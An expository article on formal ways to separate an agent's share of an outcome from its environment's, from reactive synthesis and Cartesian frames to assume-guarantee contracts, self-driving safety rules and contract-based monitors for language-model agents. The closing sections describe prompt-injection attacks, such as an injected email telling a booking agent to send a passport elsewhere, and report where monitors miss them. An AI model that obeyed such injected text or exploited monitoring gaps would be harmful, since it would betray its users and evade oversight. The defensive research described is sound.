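# Separating what an agent controls from what the environment decides in objectives

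## What an agent controls and what it does not

An agent here is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of control software, and an objective defines what counts as success for it. Many objectives name outcomes that the agent only partly controls. These outcomes also depend on the environment, which is everything outside the agent that affects what happens, including chance and other agents. Researchers in formal methods, control engineering and decision theory have built tools for separating the agent's part in such an outcome from the environment's part.

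Suppose a delivery robot's job is to get a parcel into a resident's hands. The robot controls whether it stands at the door holding out the parcel, but the resident controls whether the door opens, and success requires both. The designer could give the robot the objective "The resident has the parcel", which is what everybody wants, but nothing the robot does can guarantee it. "The robot holds out the parcel at the door" is entirely within the robot's control, but the robot could meet it at three in the morning without ringing the bell. "If the door opens, the resident gets the parcel" seems to divide the responsibility fairly, but it is also true whenever the door stays shut, whatever kept it shut.

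Each sentence gives the robot a different job, and the differences turn on what the robot controls.

### Inputs, outputs and strategies

Reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science, models the robot's situation as a game. *Controller and Program Synthesis* (Tripakis, 2019) contrasts synthesis with verification. In verification, an engineer writes a program and then checks it against formal properties, whereas in synthesis the engineer writes the properties and a tool generates a program that satisfies them. Alonzo Church posed the reactive version of the problem in 1957. Büchi and Landweber published a solution in 1969, and Rabin published another in 1972.

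What the tool has to produce is a reactive module. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, describe it as a device that works in cycles. In each cycle it reads the values of its input variables and then assigns values to its output variables. For the robot, "the door is open" is an input and "the robot is offering the parcel" is an output. Write U for the set of possible input readings and Y for the set of possible output assignments. A module is then a function

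r : U⁺ → Y

where U⁺ contains every finite, non-empty sequence of readings. The current output may depend on everything the module has read up to and including the present cycle, and on nothing after it. A rule of this kind, which gives the next action for every history of inputs, is a strategy.

The environment is the opposing player. It supplies an input, the module answers with an output, the environment supplies the next input, and so on without end. A specification sorts the resulting infinite sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A strategy wins if every sequence that can arise under it is acceptable. The specification is *realizable* if some strategy wins, that is, if

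there is an r such that, for every input sequence u₁u₂u₃…, the play u₁y₁u₂y₂… is acceptable.

This standard is harsh because the definition does not account for likelihood, so a resident who never answers the door counts as much as one who opens it at the first knock.

Engineers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It adds to ordinary "and", "or" and "if" a few operators that refer to later cycles:

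- *always* φ, written G φ: φ holds in the present cycle and in every later one;
- *eventually* φ, written F φ: φ holds in the present cycle or in some later one;
- *next* φ, written X φ: φ holds in the following cycle;
- φ *weak until* ψ, written φ W ψ: φ holds in every cycle before the one in which ψ first holds, and if ψ never holds, φ holds forever.

With "open" as the input and "offer" as the output, each candidate job for the robot becomes a formula that is either realizable or not.

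| Formula | In words | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
| F (open ∧ offer) | at some point the door is open while the robot offers the parcel | no: the door may never open |
| G offer | the robot offers the parcel in every cycle | yes |
| F open → F (open ∧ offer) | if the door ever opens, the robot is offering at some such moment | yes: offer in every cycle |
| offer W open | the robot keeps offering until the door opens | yes: offer in every cycle |
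| G (open → X offer) | after every cycle with an open door, the robot offers in the next | yes |
| G (offer ↔ X open) | the robot offers exactly in the cycles just before the door is open | no: it needs foresight |

The "until" here must be weak, because ordinary "until" also requires the awaited event to happen. Under the ordinary reading, "the robot keeps offering until the door opens" would require the robot to get the door open and would be unrealizable.

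The two failures in the table have different causes. F (open ∧ offer) fails because the robot cannot open the door. G (offer ↔ X open) fails because the robot lacks information. For every possible sequence of openings, some sequence of offers satisfies the formula. But realizability requires one strategy, chosen in advance, that works for all of them, and the robot must decide whether to offer before it knows whether the door will be open at the next step.

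In games of this type, one side always has a winning strategy, so if a specification is unrealizable, some strategy for choosing inputs defeats every module. The resident defeats F (open ∧ offer) by never opening, and defeats the foresight formula by watching whether the robot is offering and doing the opposite in the next cycle. An input is therefore a variable that someone or something other than the agent sets, but it may still respond to what the agent has done.

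### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Realizability is a property of a whole specification, but it is also useful to know which individual facts an agent can settle. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) proposes a framework for this that needs neither time nor variables. It defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that maps each a in A and e in E to a world a·e in W. A finite frame is a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and worlds as entries.

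A property of the world, such as "the ground is wet", corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. The definitions are then short:

- The agent can *ensure* S if there is an a in A such that a·e is in S for every e in E. One whole row lies inside S.
- The agent can *prevent* S if there is an a in A such that a·e is outside S for every e in E. One whole row lies outside S, which is the same as ensuring the complement of S.
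- The agent *controls* S if it can do both.

Garrabrant's running example has an agent that carries an umbrella or leaves it at home, and weather that turns out rainy or sunny.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **carry** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **leave** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Suppose the agent gets wet only in the world with rain and no umbrella. Four properties then come out as follows.

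| Property | Can ensure? | Can prevent? | Controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella carried | yes, by carrying | yes, by leaving | yes |
| gets wet | no | yes, by carrying | no |
| stays dry | yes, by carrying | no | no |
| rain | no | no | no |

So "stay dry" is a reasonable objective for this agent, because an objective only needs to be something the agent can ensure. The agent does not control whether it stays dry, since control would also require being able to get wet, and on a sunny day it stays dry even without its umbrella. It might therefore fail at "get wet" through no fault of its own, and it has no way to achieve "make it rain".

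Of the sixteen sets of worlds in this frame, Garrabrant lists seven that the agent can ensure and two that it controls, "umbrella carried" and its complement. If the agent sees the weather before choosing, it has four options instead of two, because it can also carry the umbrella exactly when it rains or exactly when the sun shines. It then controls two more sets, "the umbrella matches the weather" and its complement. The agent still cannot control whether it rains, but seeing the weather lets it control the relation between an input and its response. Several of the robot's realizable formulas, such as G (open → X offer), describe a relation of this type.

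Another of Garrabrant's variations shows how brittle the strict definition is. It adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row then includes the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing, not even whether it carries its umbrella. It can still ensure "umbrella carried, or meteor". A person who sets an objective could write that exception into the property or delete the meteor column from the frame. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a later paper of the same title, calls this deletion *assuming*. Deleting columns never shrinks what the agent controls, since each row then has fewer worlds to keep inside or outside S. Engineers do the same thing when they write specifications with guarantees that hold under stated assumptions.

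A reactive synthesis problem can be written as a Cartesian frame whose rows are strategies, whose columns are infinite input sequences, and whose worlds are the complete histories that result. A specification is realizable exactly when the agent can ensure the set of histories that satisfy it.

### Events that a supervisor may not disable

Control engineers make a similar division. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory of systems that change when events occur, such as a part arriving, a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. The theory divides the set of events Σ into controllable events, Σ_c, and uncontrollable events, Σ_u. A *supervisor* observes the sequence of events so far and chooses which controllable events to disable at the next step, but it must leave every uncontrollable event enabled. An event may be uncontrollable because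 it happens by chance or because, as *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) puts it, the system has a kind of "volition" of its own. In the basic theory, a supervisor can only forbid events, and the theory's founders chose the word to distinguish it from a controller, which in ordinary control engineering forces things to happen.

What can such a supervisor achieve? Let L be the set of event strings that the unsupervised system, called the plant, can produce. Let K be the set of strings that the designer wants to allow, and K̄ the set of all beginnings of strings in K. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

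K̄Σ_u ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

The condition requires that no uncontrollable event can take the system out of the wanted behaviour. If a string begins some wanted string, and the plant can produce that string followed by an uncontrollable event, then the longer string must also begin some wanted string. Ramadge and Wonham state that a supervisor can make a non-empty K the exact behaviour of the supervised plant if and only if K is controllable and contains every beginning of each of its strings.

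One of their examples is a machine with three states. An idle machine can start work; a working machine can finish and return to idle, or break down; a broken machine can be repaired and return to idle. Suppose breakdown is uncontrollable and the designer wants no breakdowns. The string "start" begins a wanted string, but the plant can follow it with a breakdown, and "start, break down" begins no wanted string. The condition therefore fails, and no supervisor can let the machine work while guaranteeing that it never breaks down.

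When K is not controllable, the designer can use its largest controllable part instead, which always exists. For finite-state systems, an algorithm finds this part in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states. For the machine, it contains only the empty string, so the supervisor never lets the machine start. If the designer would tolerate one breakdown, the machine runs until it first breaks, is repaired, and then never starts again.

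Wonham and colleagues recognised that a supervisor can often satisfy a specification trivially by disabling every controllable event, so the theory requires the *maximally permissive* supervisor, the one that leaves the plant as much of its behaviour as the specification allows. This does not help the machine's owner, because "no breakdowns" permits nothing beyond standing idle. The standard requirement that the system always be able to complete its tasks does not help either, because the idle state marks completed work in Ramadge and Wonham's model, and a machine that never leaves that state meets the requirement.

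The method gives a sensible result on their maze puzzle. A cat and a mouse start in separate rooms of a five-room maze with one-way doors, some for the cat and some for the mouse. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's, but it never decides where the cat goes. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor leaves both animals free to move at first. Once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor confines the mouse and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor confines the cat and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can get back.

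### Control and influence

The supervisor cannot disable a breakdown, but it can prevent all breakdowns by forbidding the machine to start. Ramadge and Wonham classify an event by whether the supervisor can disable it at the moment when it could occur, so they count a breakdown as uncontrollable. In a Cartesian frame over whole histories, the supervisor can prevent the property "a breakdown occurs at some time", though it cannot ensure it, because a machine that starts may finish its work every time. Both answers are correct, because an event that the agent cannot disable when it is about to occur can still depend on what the agent did earlier.

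*Influence* is a looser relation than control. Suppose the robot at the door can ring the bell or stay quiet. Its designer does not know what type of resident is behind the door and considers three possibilities.

| | opens anyway | never opens | opens only for the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ring** | open | shut | open |
| **keep quiet** | open | shut | shut |

The robot cannot ensure that the door opens, because one resident never opens it, and cannot keep it closed, because another opens it regardless of what the robot does. By the definitions above, the door is as much outside the robot's control as rain is outside the umbrella-carrier's. But the cases differ, because with the resident who waits for the bell, the robot's choice determines whether the door opens.

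A lemma in Garrabrant's slides gives an exact test for *observable* properties, meaning that the agent can make its choice depend on them in any way it likes. If S is observable, every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. In the umbrella frame, "rain" passes because the rain column is all rain and the sun column has none. "The door opens" fails because the last column contains one outcome where it opens and one where it doesn't. A natural definition is that an agent influences S when at least one column is mixed in this way. Control is much stronger, since it requires one row wholly inside S and another wholly outside, which makes *every* column mixed.

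The lemma follows from a paradox. Suppose a resident opens the door only when the bell rings, and the robot tries to follow the rule "ring if the door stays shut, keep quiet if it opens". If the robot rings, the door opens, so it should have kept quiet. If it keeps quiet, the door stays shut, so it should have rung. No option in the frame can therefore implement the rule. Garrabrant derives from the lemma that if the environment has at least one option, nothing is both controllable and observable for the same agent in the same frame.

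Real robots avoid the paradox because they read and act in sequence. The robot reads that the door is shut, rings, and reads again. Each reading is fixed by the time the robot has it, but the next one may depend on what the robot does in between. Calling a variable an "input" therefore means only that the environment sets its value, which may still depend on the agent's earlier behaviour.

In the basic game of reactive synthesis, the environment may supply any input after any history, so the agent's outputs never rule out an input. The agent gains influence once the designer makes the permitted inputs depend on earlier outputs, for example by specifying that the door cannot open while a heavy parcel leans against it. In supervisory control, the plant's prescribed behaviour contains this information, and Schmuck and colleagues treat that behaviour as the counterpart of an assumption about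 the environment. In both settings, the model that describes how the world responds also describes, in effect, which of the agent's actions would change the inputs.

Influence also comes in degrees, which these definitions cannot express because ensuring and preventing are all-or-nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities over environments as future work. Suppose that 20 per cent of residents open the door whether or not the robot rings, 10 per cent never open it and 70 per cent open it only if the robot rings. Ringing then raises the chance of an open door from 20 to 90 per cent, so a robot rewarded for each delivery has a strong reason to ring, as it should. But the matrix would be the same if the robot set off the fire alarm instead of ringing, so it does not show whether a way of influencing residents is acceptable. Causal diagrams, which represent variables and their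 effects on one another, are better suited to working out when an objective gives an agent a reason to use its influence.

### The boundary as a modelling choice

All of this assumes a line between agent and environment, and one can fairly object that the line is an artefact of the model. The robot's battery runs down, heat slows its processor, its owner can rewrite its software, and its own wheels are part of the traffic in the corridor. It is unclear whether the battery belongs to the agent or the environment. Writers on alignment theory call such agents *embedded* because they are made of the same stuff as their surroundings, and the surroundings can change them. Rohin Shah, who summarised Garrabrant's framework for the *Alignment Newsletter*, credits earlier work on embedded agency with making it clear that no sharp line separates an agent from its environment. Decades before, Ramadge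 and Wonham granted that the sharp separation of plant and supervisor may seem artificial in some cases, especially computer systems, but defended it because it makes it easier to say exactly what behaviour is wanted.

The framework accommodates the objection by comparing several ways of drawing the line between agent and environment. Each frame is one way among others of dividing the world. Shah gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each press a big red button. As a team they control whether the button gets pressed. Alice alone can ensure that it does, by pressing it, but she cannot prevent it, because Bob might press it. In her frame, Bob is part of the environment. Moving a choice from the agent to the environment in this way is called *externalizing*, and it also works within a single mind. In Shah's other example, Alice decides between cooking and eating out, and then picks a recipe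 or a restaurant. If the first decision is externalized, "cook tonight" becomes an input to the part of Alice that picks the recipe.

Morphisms give an exact way to compare two frames over the same worlds, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A *morphism* from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for all a in A and f in F. It lets the agent of C play against the environment of D. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that if such a morphism exists, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can ensure, and controls everything that C's agent controls. Ensuring carries over because if a·e is in S for every e, then g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) is in S for every f. Fixing Bob's choice gives a morphism from Alice's frame to the team's frame, so the team controls everything Alice controls.

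In a more everyday example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver values a seaside route at 1 on a rainy day, 5 on a cloudy day and 7 on a sunny day, and a highway at 5 in any weather. The driver can therefore ensure a value of at least 5. The driver then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather and can now ensure at least 6, although neither the weather nor the driver's power over it has changed.

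Whether an objective can separate the agent's part from the environment's also depends on how finely the worlds are described. In the button game, if a world records only whether somebody pressed, Alice can fail the objective "the button stays unpressed" through Bob's action alone. If a world records who pressed, the objective can instead be "Alice does not press", which she controls. In the umbrella example, if worlds are described only as wet or dry, the row for carrying the umbrella is "dry, dry" and the row for leaving it is "wet, dry". An objective over these worlds cannot mention the umbrella or the rain, so it cannot separate the agent's part from the weather's.

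Shah acknowledges that the reply has limits. A frame starts from free choice among options, so it describes agency from the inside and does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. It offers no method for finding agents inside a neural network. It also lets almost anything count as an agent. In a deliberately odd example, Shah has the atmosphere "choose" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets melt or stay frozen. Under the definitions, the atmosphere can prevent a hot world but controls nothing.

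So the mathematics gives a way to compare frames but not to choose one, and the choice matters for the delivery robot. If the agent is the robot alone, the order that sends it to an address is an input. If the agent also includes the dispatch software that accepts or refuses orders, the agent partly controls the number of orders, which makes the objective "deliver every accepted order" much easier to meet.

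## Contracts that state what is assumed and what is promised

After separating an agent from its environment, a designer next specifies what each is expected to do. Engineers do this with an *assume-guarantee contract*, which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component itself. For example, a refrigerator's maker guarantees that it will keep food cold, assuming the socket supplies power. If the milk sours because the power failed, the maker hasn't broken the contract, since the assumption didn't hold.

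Much of the demand for such contracts comes from supply chains, where a manufacturer that buys parts from several firms wants to know, before anyone builds them, that the parts will work together. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, 2018) covers the theory at book length, and *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) presents its algebra.

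### The algebra

Let B be the set of all behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete history of every variable in the system. A component M is the set of behaviours it can exhibit. Two components running together can exhibit only the behaviours that both allow, so composition is intersection. A contract is a pair C = (A, G) of subsets of B. A component M implements the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

and an environment E is valid if E ⊆ A.

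The first condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains every behaviour outside A. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, a step called *saturation*, therefore changes neither the implementations nor the valid environments. Incer and colleagues use the saturated version as the standard form because two saturated contracts with the same implementations and environments are identical.

A contract is *consistent* if it has at least one implementation and *compatible* if it has at least one valid environment. Both tests are weak: a contract that assumes nothing and guarantees "the door opens" passes them because the door opens in some histories, yet no delivery robot could honour it. The tests cannot detect this problem because the sets alone do not record who opens the door.

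*Refinement* tells a buyer when one part can safely replace another. For saturated contracts, C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

A replacement must assume no more than the original and promise at least as much. For example, a refrigerator that keeps food cold through power cuts of up to an hour refines an ordinary one, because it also works whenever the ordinary one does.

Composition gives the contract for a whole system from the contracts for its parts:

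C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂ ).

The guarantee is that the system keeps both promises. The assumption has an extra term because the outside world need not rule out histories that the two components together already rule out. Incer and colleagues derive the formula from the principle that any two implementations must together implement the composite, and that each, combined with a valid environment of the composite, must be a valid environment for the other.

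We can describe a history of the refrigerator and a socket by whether the power stays on and whether the food stays cold. The refrigerator's contract assumes that the power stays on and guarantees that the food stays cold, while the socket's contract assumes nothing and guarantees that the power stays on.

| History | Refrigerator's assumption | Refrigerator's saturated guarantee | Socket's guarantee | Both guarantees |
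|---|---|---|---|---|
| power, cold | holds | holds | holds | hold |
| power, warm | holds | fails | holds | fail |
| no power, cold | fails | holds | fails | fail |
| no power, warm | fails | holds | fails | fail |

The composite guarantee contains only the first row. The composite assumption contains all four rows, because A₁ ∩ A₂ holds in the first two and some guarantee fails in the last three. So the pair promises cold food and assumes nothing about the outside world, since the socket's guarantee has *discharged* the refrigerator's assumption.

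A more realistic socket would promise power only while the mains is on. The formula then yields the assumption "the mains is on, or the food gets warm although the socket has power". Working parts never produce the second case, so in practice the owner has to supply only the mains. The guarantees must be saturated here, because with the unsaturated guarantees "cold" and "power", the same formula would make the pair promise cold food during a blackout. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) avoids this error with a longer formula for unsaturated contracts, in which the combined guarantee is (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂).

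The algebra can also work backwards, from a goal and one finished part to the part still missing. If C is the contract for the whole and C′ the contract for the part in hand, the *quotient* is

C / C′ = ( A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′) ).

Suppose the owner wants cold food whenever the mains is on and already has the refrigerator. The quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part that still secures this goal. It requires the missing part to deliver power to the refrigerator whenever the mains is on and the refrigerator meets its own contract. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) applies the quotient to delegation, where the missing part is the agent that takes over a share of the work.

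### Promises that depend on each other

The socket satisfied the refrigerator's assumption without assuming anything about the refrigerator. Real components often depend on each other. Suppose the socket keeps its voltage steady provided the refrigerator draws less than ten amps, and the refrigerator draws less than ten amps provided the voltage is steady. The composition formula gives the guarantee "both hold or neither does" under the assumption "at least one holds". Nothing outside the two components can ensure that assumption, so the formula does not establish that the voltage stays steady and the draw stays low.

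Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy avoid this circularity by reading a contract moment by moment. If the assumption has held at every earlier moment, the guarantee must hold now. Filippidis and Murray, in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, credit them with introducing this style of reasoning for distributed systems. Suppose that something goes wrong in the refrigerator and socket, and consider the first moment at which it does. Both assumptions held at every earlier moment, so both guarantees must hold at this one too. This contradicts the supposition, so nothing goes wrong.

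The argument works only if a broken promise has a first moment of failure, and not every promise does. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two processes that share variables c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, while the other copies c into d. Each process satisfies the promise that its own variable always equals 0 if the other's does, and together they keep both at 0. Each also satisfies the promise that its own variable *eventually* equals 1 if the other's does, but since both variables stay at 0, neither ever reaches 1.

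"Always 0" is a *safety* property, so any violation happens at a definite step. "Eventually 1" is a *liveness* property, which no finite history can refute because the 1 might still come. If two people each promise to apologise after the other does, both can keep their promises without either ever apologising.

Designers cannot give up liveness, because a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, as Abadi and Lamport (1993) point out in *Composing Specifications*. A supervisor that never starts its machine, for example, prevents every breakdown. Their main theorem allows the guarantees to include liveness but requires the environment assumptions to be safety properties. They expect this restriction to matter little, since specifications seldom assume that the environment must eventually act. When modules do depend on one another for progress, the contract must order their promises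 so that one comes first. Filippidis and Murray propose an algorithm that builds such contracts automatically. They also prove that in some games, circular dependencies make it impossible to build them from assumptions in the usual form, which require certain states to recur.

Reading the contract as a plain implication also lets a later event excuse an earlier failure. Suppose a refrigerator lets the food spoil on Monday and the power goes out on Thursday. The implication "if the power stays on, the food stays cold" is true for the week as a whole, because the power did not stay on. A component could exploit this only by predicting the power cut. Abadi and Lamport later replaced the implication with a stronger condition, that the guarantee must hold at least one step longer than the assumption, so the refrigerator violates the contract on Monday.

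### Receptiveness

An assumption describes the environment without obliging it to do anything. In Abadi and Lamport's keyboard example, a program can assume that the user never presses two keys at once, and its guarantees need not hold if the user does. But no program can implement the requirement "the user never presses two keys at once" unless it controls which keys the user presses.

Their formal version of this idea starts from the game between system and environment. The *realizable part* of a specification is the set of histories that some correct implementation could produce. A specification may also contain histories in which the system succeeds only because the environment missed a chance to defeat it, but no implementation can count on that. The specification is *receptive* if it equals its realizable part. A non-empty safety property is receptive exactly when only the system can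 be the first to violate it. "Two keys are never down together" is not receptive, because the user can violate it. "The program prints nothing while two keys are down" is receptive, because the program does the printing.

To apply the test, a specification has to record who makes each change as well as what changes. Abadi and Lamport describe a clock circuit that advances its value each time the environment acknowledges the last one. An "anti-clock" sends the acknowledgements and waits for its environment to advance the value. Both circuits produce the same sequence of values and acknowledgements, so a contract that specifies only this sequence cannot distinguish them. Yet a device that needs a clock would not work with an anti-clock.

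Abadi and Lamport add that a system should succeed by keeping its guarantee, not by making the environment's assumption false.

### Requirements and the facts behind them

People who commission a system rarely ask for something that passes the receptiveness test, because they care about the world outside the machine. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" around this gap. As Zave puts it, when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing". Their framework separates three kinds of statement:

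- *Domain knowledge*, K, describes how the world behaves whether or not anyone builds the machine.
- A *requirement*, R, describes how somebody wants the world to be.
- A *specification*, S, describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms that the machine can observe and control.

The designer's task is to find an S such that

S and K together imply R.

For the delivery robot, R might be "the resident has the parcel by six o'clock". K might be that somebody is at home, and that residents open the door within a minute of hearing the bell and take a parcel held out to them. S could then be "ring by five to six and hold out the parcel for two minutes", which the robot can do on its own. If it never rings, the robot is at fault. If it meets S but nobody is home, R still fails, because the designer assumed something false.

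K plays much the same role as the assumption in a contract, but the framework makes it harder to treat K as a formality. Someone has to check whether residents actually answer within a minute, because even a realizable specification can be useless if nobody has checked.

### A contract between drivers

Drivers rely on assumptions about each other, and none can guarantee never to be in a crash. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a lorry that swerves into it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye started from this limit in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their rules, called *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), promise that a self-driving car will not *cause* a crash, which is weaker than promising that it will never be in one.

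The rule for following another car shows the contract most clearly. The driver behind assumes that the car in front will never brake harder than b_max. In return, the driver behind promises to keep a safe distance and, if the gap becomes too short, to start braking within a response time ρ at a rate of at least b_min. During the response time the rear car may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. If v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's, the safe distance is

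d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). During its 1 s response time, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², covering 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaching 22 m/s. It then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s² and needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 m to stop, while the front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s² and stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

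Every number in the formula is a term of the contract, and the distance is sensitive to them:

| Term changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 56.5 m |
| rear car promises to brake at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |
| rear car can manage only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 76.7 m |
| front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| front car may stop dead, as if it hit a wall | 81.5 m |

A rear car that keeps 56.5 m and brakes at 4 m/s² will hit a front car that brakes at 10 m/s². Under the contract, the front car is at fault because it braked harder than its terms allow. If both drivers keep to their terms, the cars do not touch, and the same reasoning extends along a queue of cars in which each driver depends on the next. The assumptions can safely be circular because braking limits and distances are safety properties, so any breach happens first at a specific moment and is committed by a specific driver.

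Critics have mostly objected to the terms. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined what happens when slopes, bends and road surfaces change how well cars can brake, including halfway through an emergency stop. They concluded that allowing for the worst case can make a car much more cautious, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. The distances are already long by human standards, since 56.5 m is a gap of 2.8 seconds and driving schools commonly teach two. In dense traffic other drivers will move into a gap that long, and the car must then fall back to restore it.

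Koopman and colleagues also extended the formula to cover collisions that happen before the cars stop. The original doesn't cover these because it compares only the cars' stopping positions. Suppose the front car is a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and the rear car's promised braking is 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 m. If the lorry brakes, it travels 18 m in the first second while the car behind travels up to 21 m, so they collide before the rear driver has touched the brake. The formula is safe only if the rear car's promised braking is no stronger than the maximum braking assumed for the car ahead, or if someone adds a check for collisions before the cars stop.

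Another objection is that minimising blame is the wrong goal. Passengers want to arrive unhurt, and a car that is never at fault could still be in many crashes. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid a crash that others would cause if it can do so without causing another. The promise still depends on accurate perception, since a car that overestimates the distance ahead can follow the formula exactly and still be too close.

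The approach has influenced standards, but it has done less to settle the argument about numbers. In 2022 IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated driving must make about other road users. It lists the kinds of assumption developers should state (their K, in Zave and Jackson's terms), such as how hard another car might brake, and leaves the values to developers and regulators.

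### Contracts for language-model agents

In 2026, researchers began to write contracts of this type for agents built on large language models, which act by calling tools such as a payment service or a mail program. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that monitors those calls. It divides the facts it can check into those the agent decides, such as which tool it calls and with what arguments, and those the environment decides, such as tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions. A contract's assumption may mention only facts the environment decides, while its guarantee may mention both kinds.

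One ContrAgent contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If an approved agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs. For each contract, it tracks whether the assumption has permanently failed, the guarantee has permanently failed while the assumption could still hold, or neither has happened yet. A report can therefore attribute a failure to the agent or to its surroundings. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

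Xiao and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property, checking during the run finds a violation if and only if checking the finished record does. A liveness guarantee, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", cannot fail until the session ends, so ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding duties and gives its verdict at the end.

The live test ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

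| Safeguard | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent, whose checks do not depend on the model's reading of the rules. These are strong results for enforcing procedures that are already written down, but coverage is less complete than the table suggests. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75%. They trace nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts left out.

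Results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, show a similar limit. On recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version that learned from the attacks reduced them to 1.7%, but the team tested it on those same attacks. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so ContrAgent had nothing to block. ContrAgent also assumes that the surrounding software reports events faithfully and that the contracts express the right policy. In these tests, a language model drafted the contracts and people reviewed them.

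Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, ask more of the agent. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call cannot break the contract, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof checks. Let C be the contract's constraint on states of the world, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting from state s, might pass through state s′. For every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

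some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C.

The first half stops the agent from getting approval for a call that the model of the tool does not cover. Without it, such a call would pass because there would be no s′ to check.

In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The constraints are a €2,000 budget, a minimum hotel rating of 7 and a rule that the passport goes only to the consulate. When an injected email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the call does not run even if the Airlock fails to recognise the email as an attack. The visa is sensibly a goal rather than a constraint, because the consulate decides whether to grant it. If the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, it collects its fee. If the consulate refuses the visa, the Airlock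 refunds the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract to its close, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, including a malicious agent. The theorem has four assumptions, none of them about the agent:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the model D includes every state that a call can really reach, including changes that others make in the meantime;
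- the Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls;
- the Airlock runs as specified.

Most of the risk comes from the second assumption, because it concerns how banks, hotels and mail servers behave. If a bank can add a fee that the model of the payment tool omits, the agent can submit a valid proof and still exceed the family's budget. Some judgements, such as a hotel's quality, cannot be captured by a formula. For these, the parties agree beforehand on an expert, which may be a language model, and accept its verdict as the truth.

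## How a system can succeed by breaking its own assumptions

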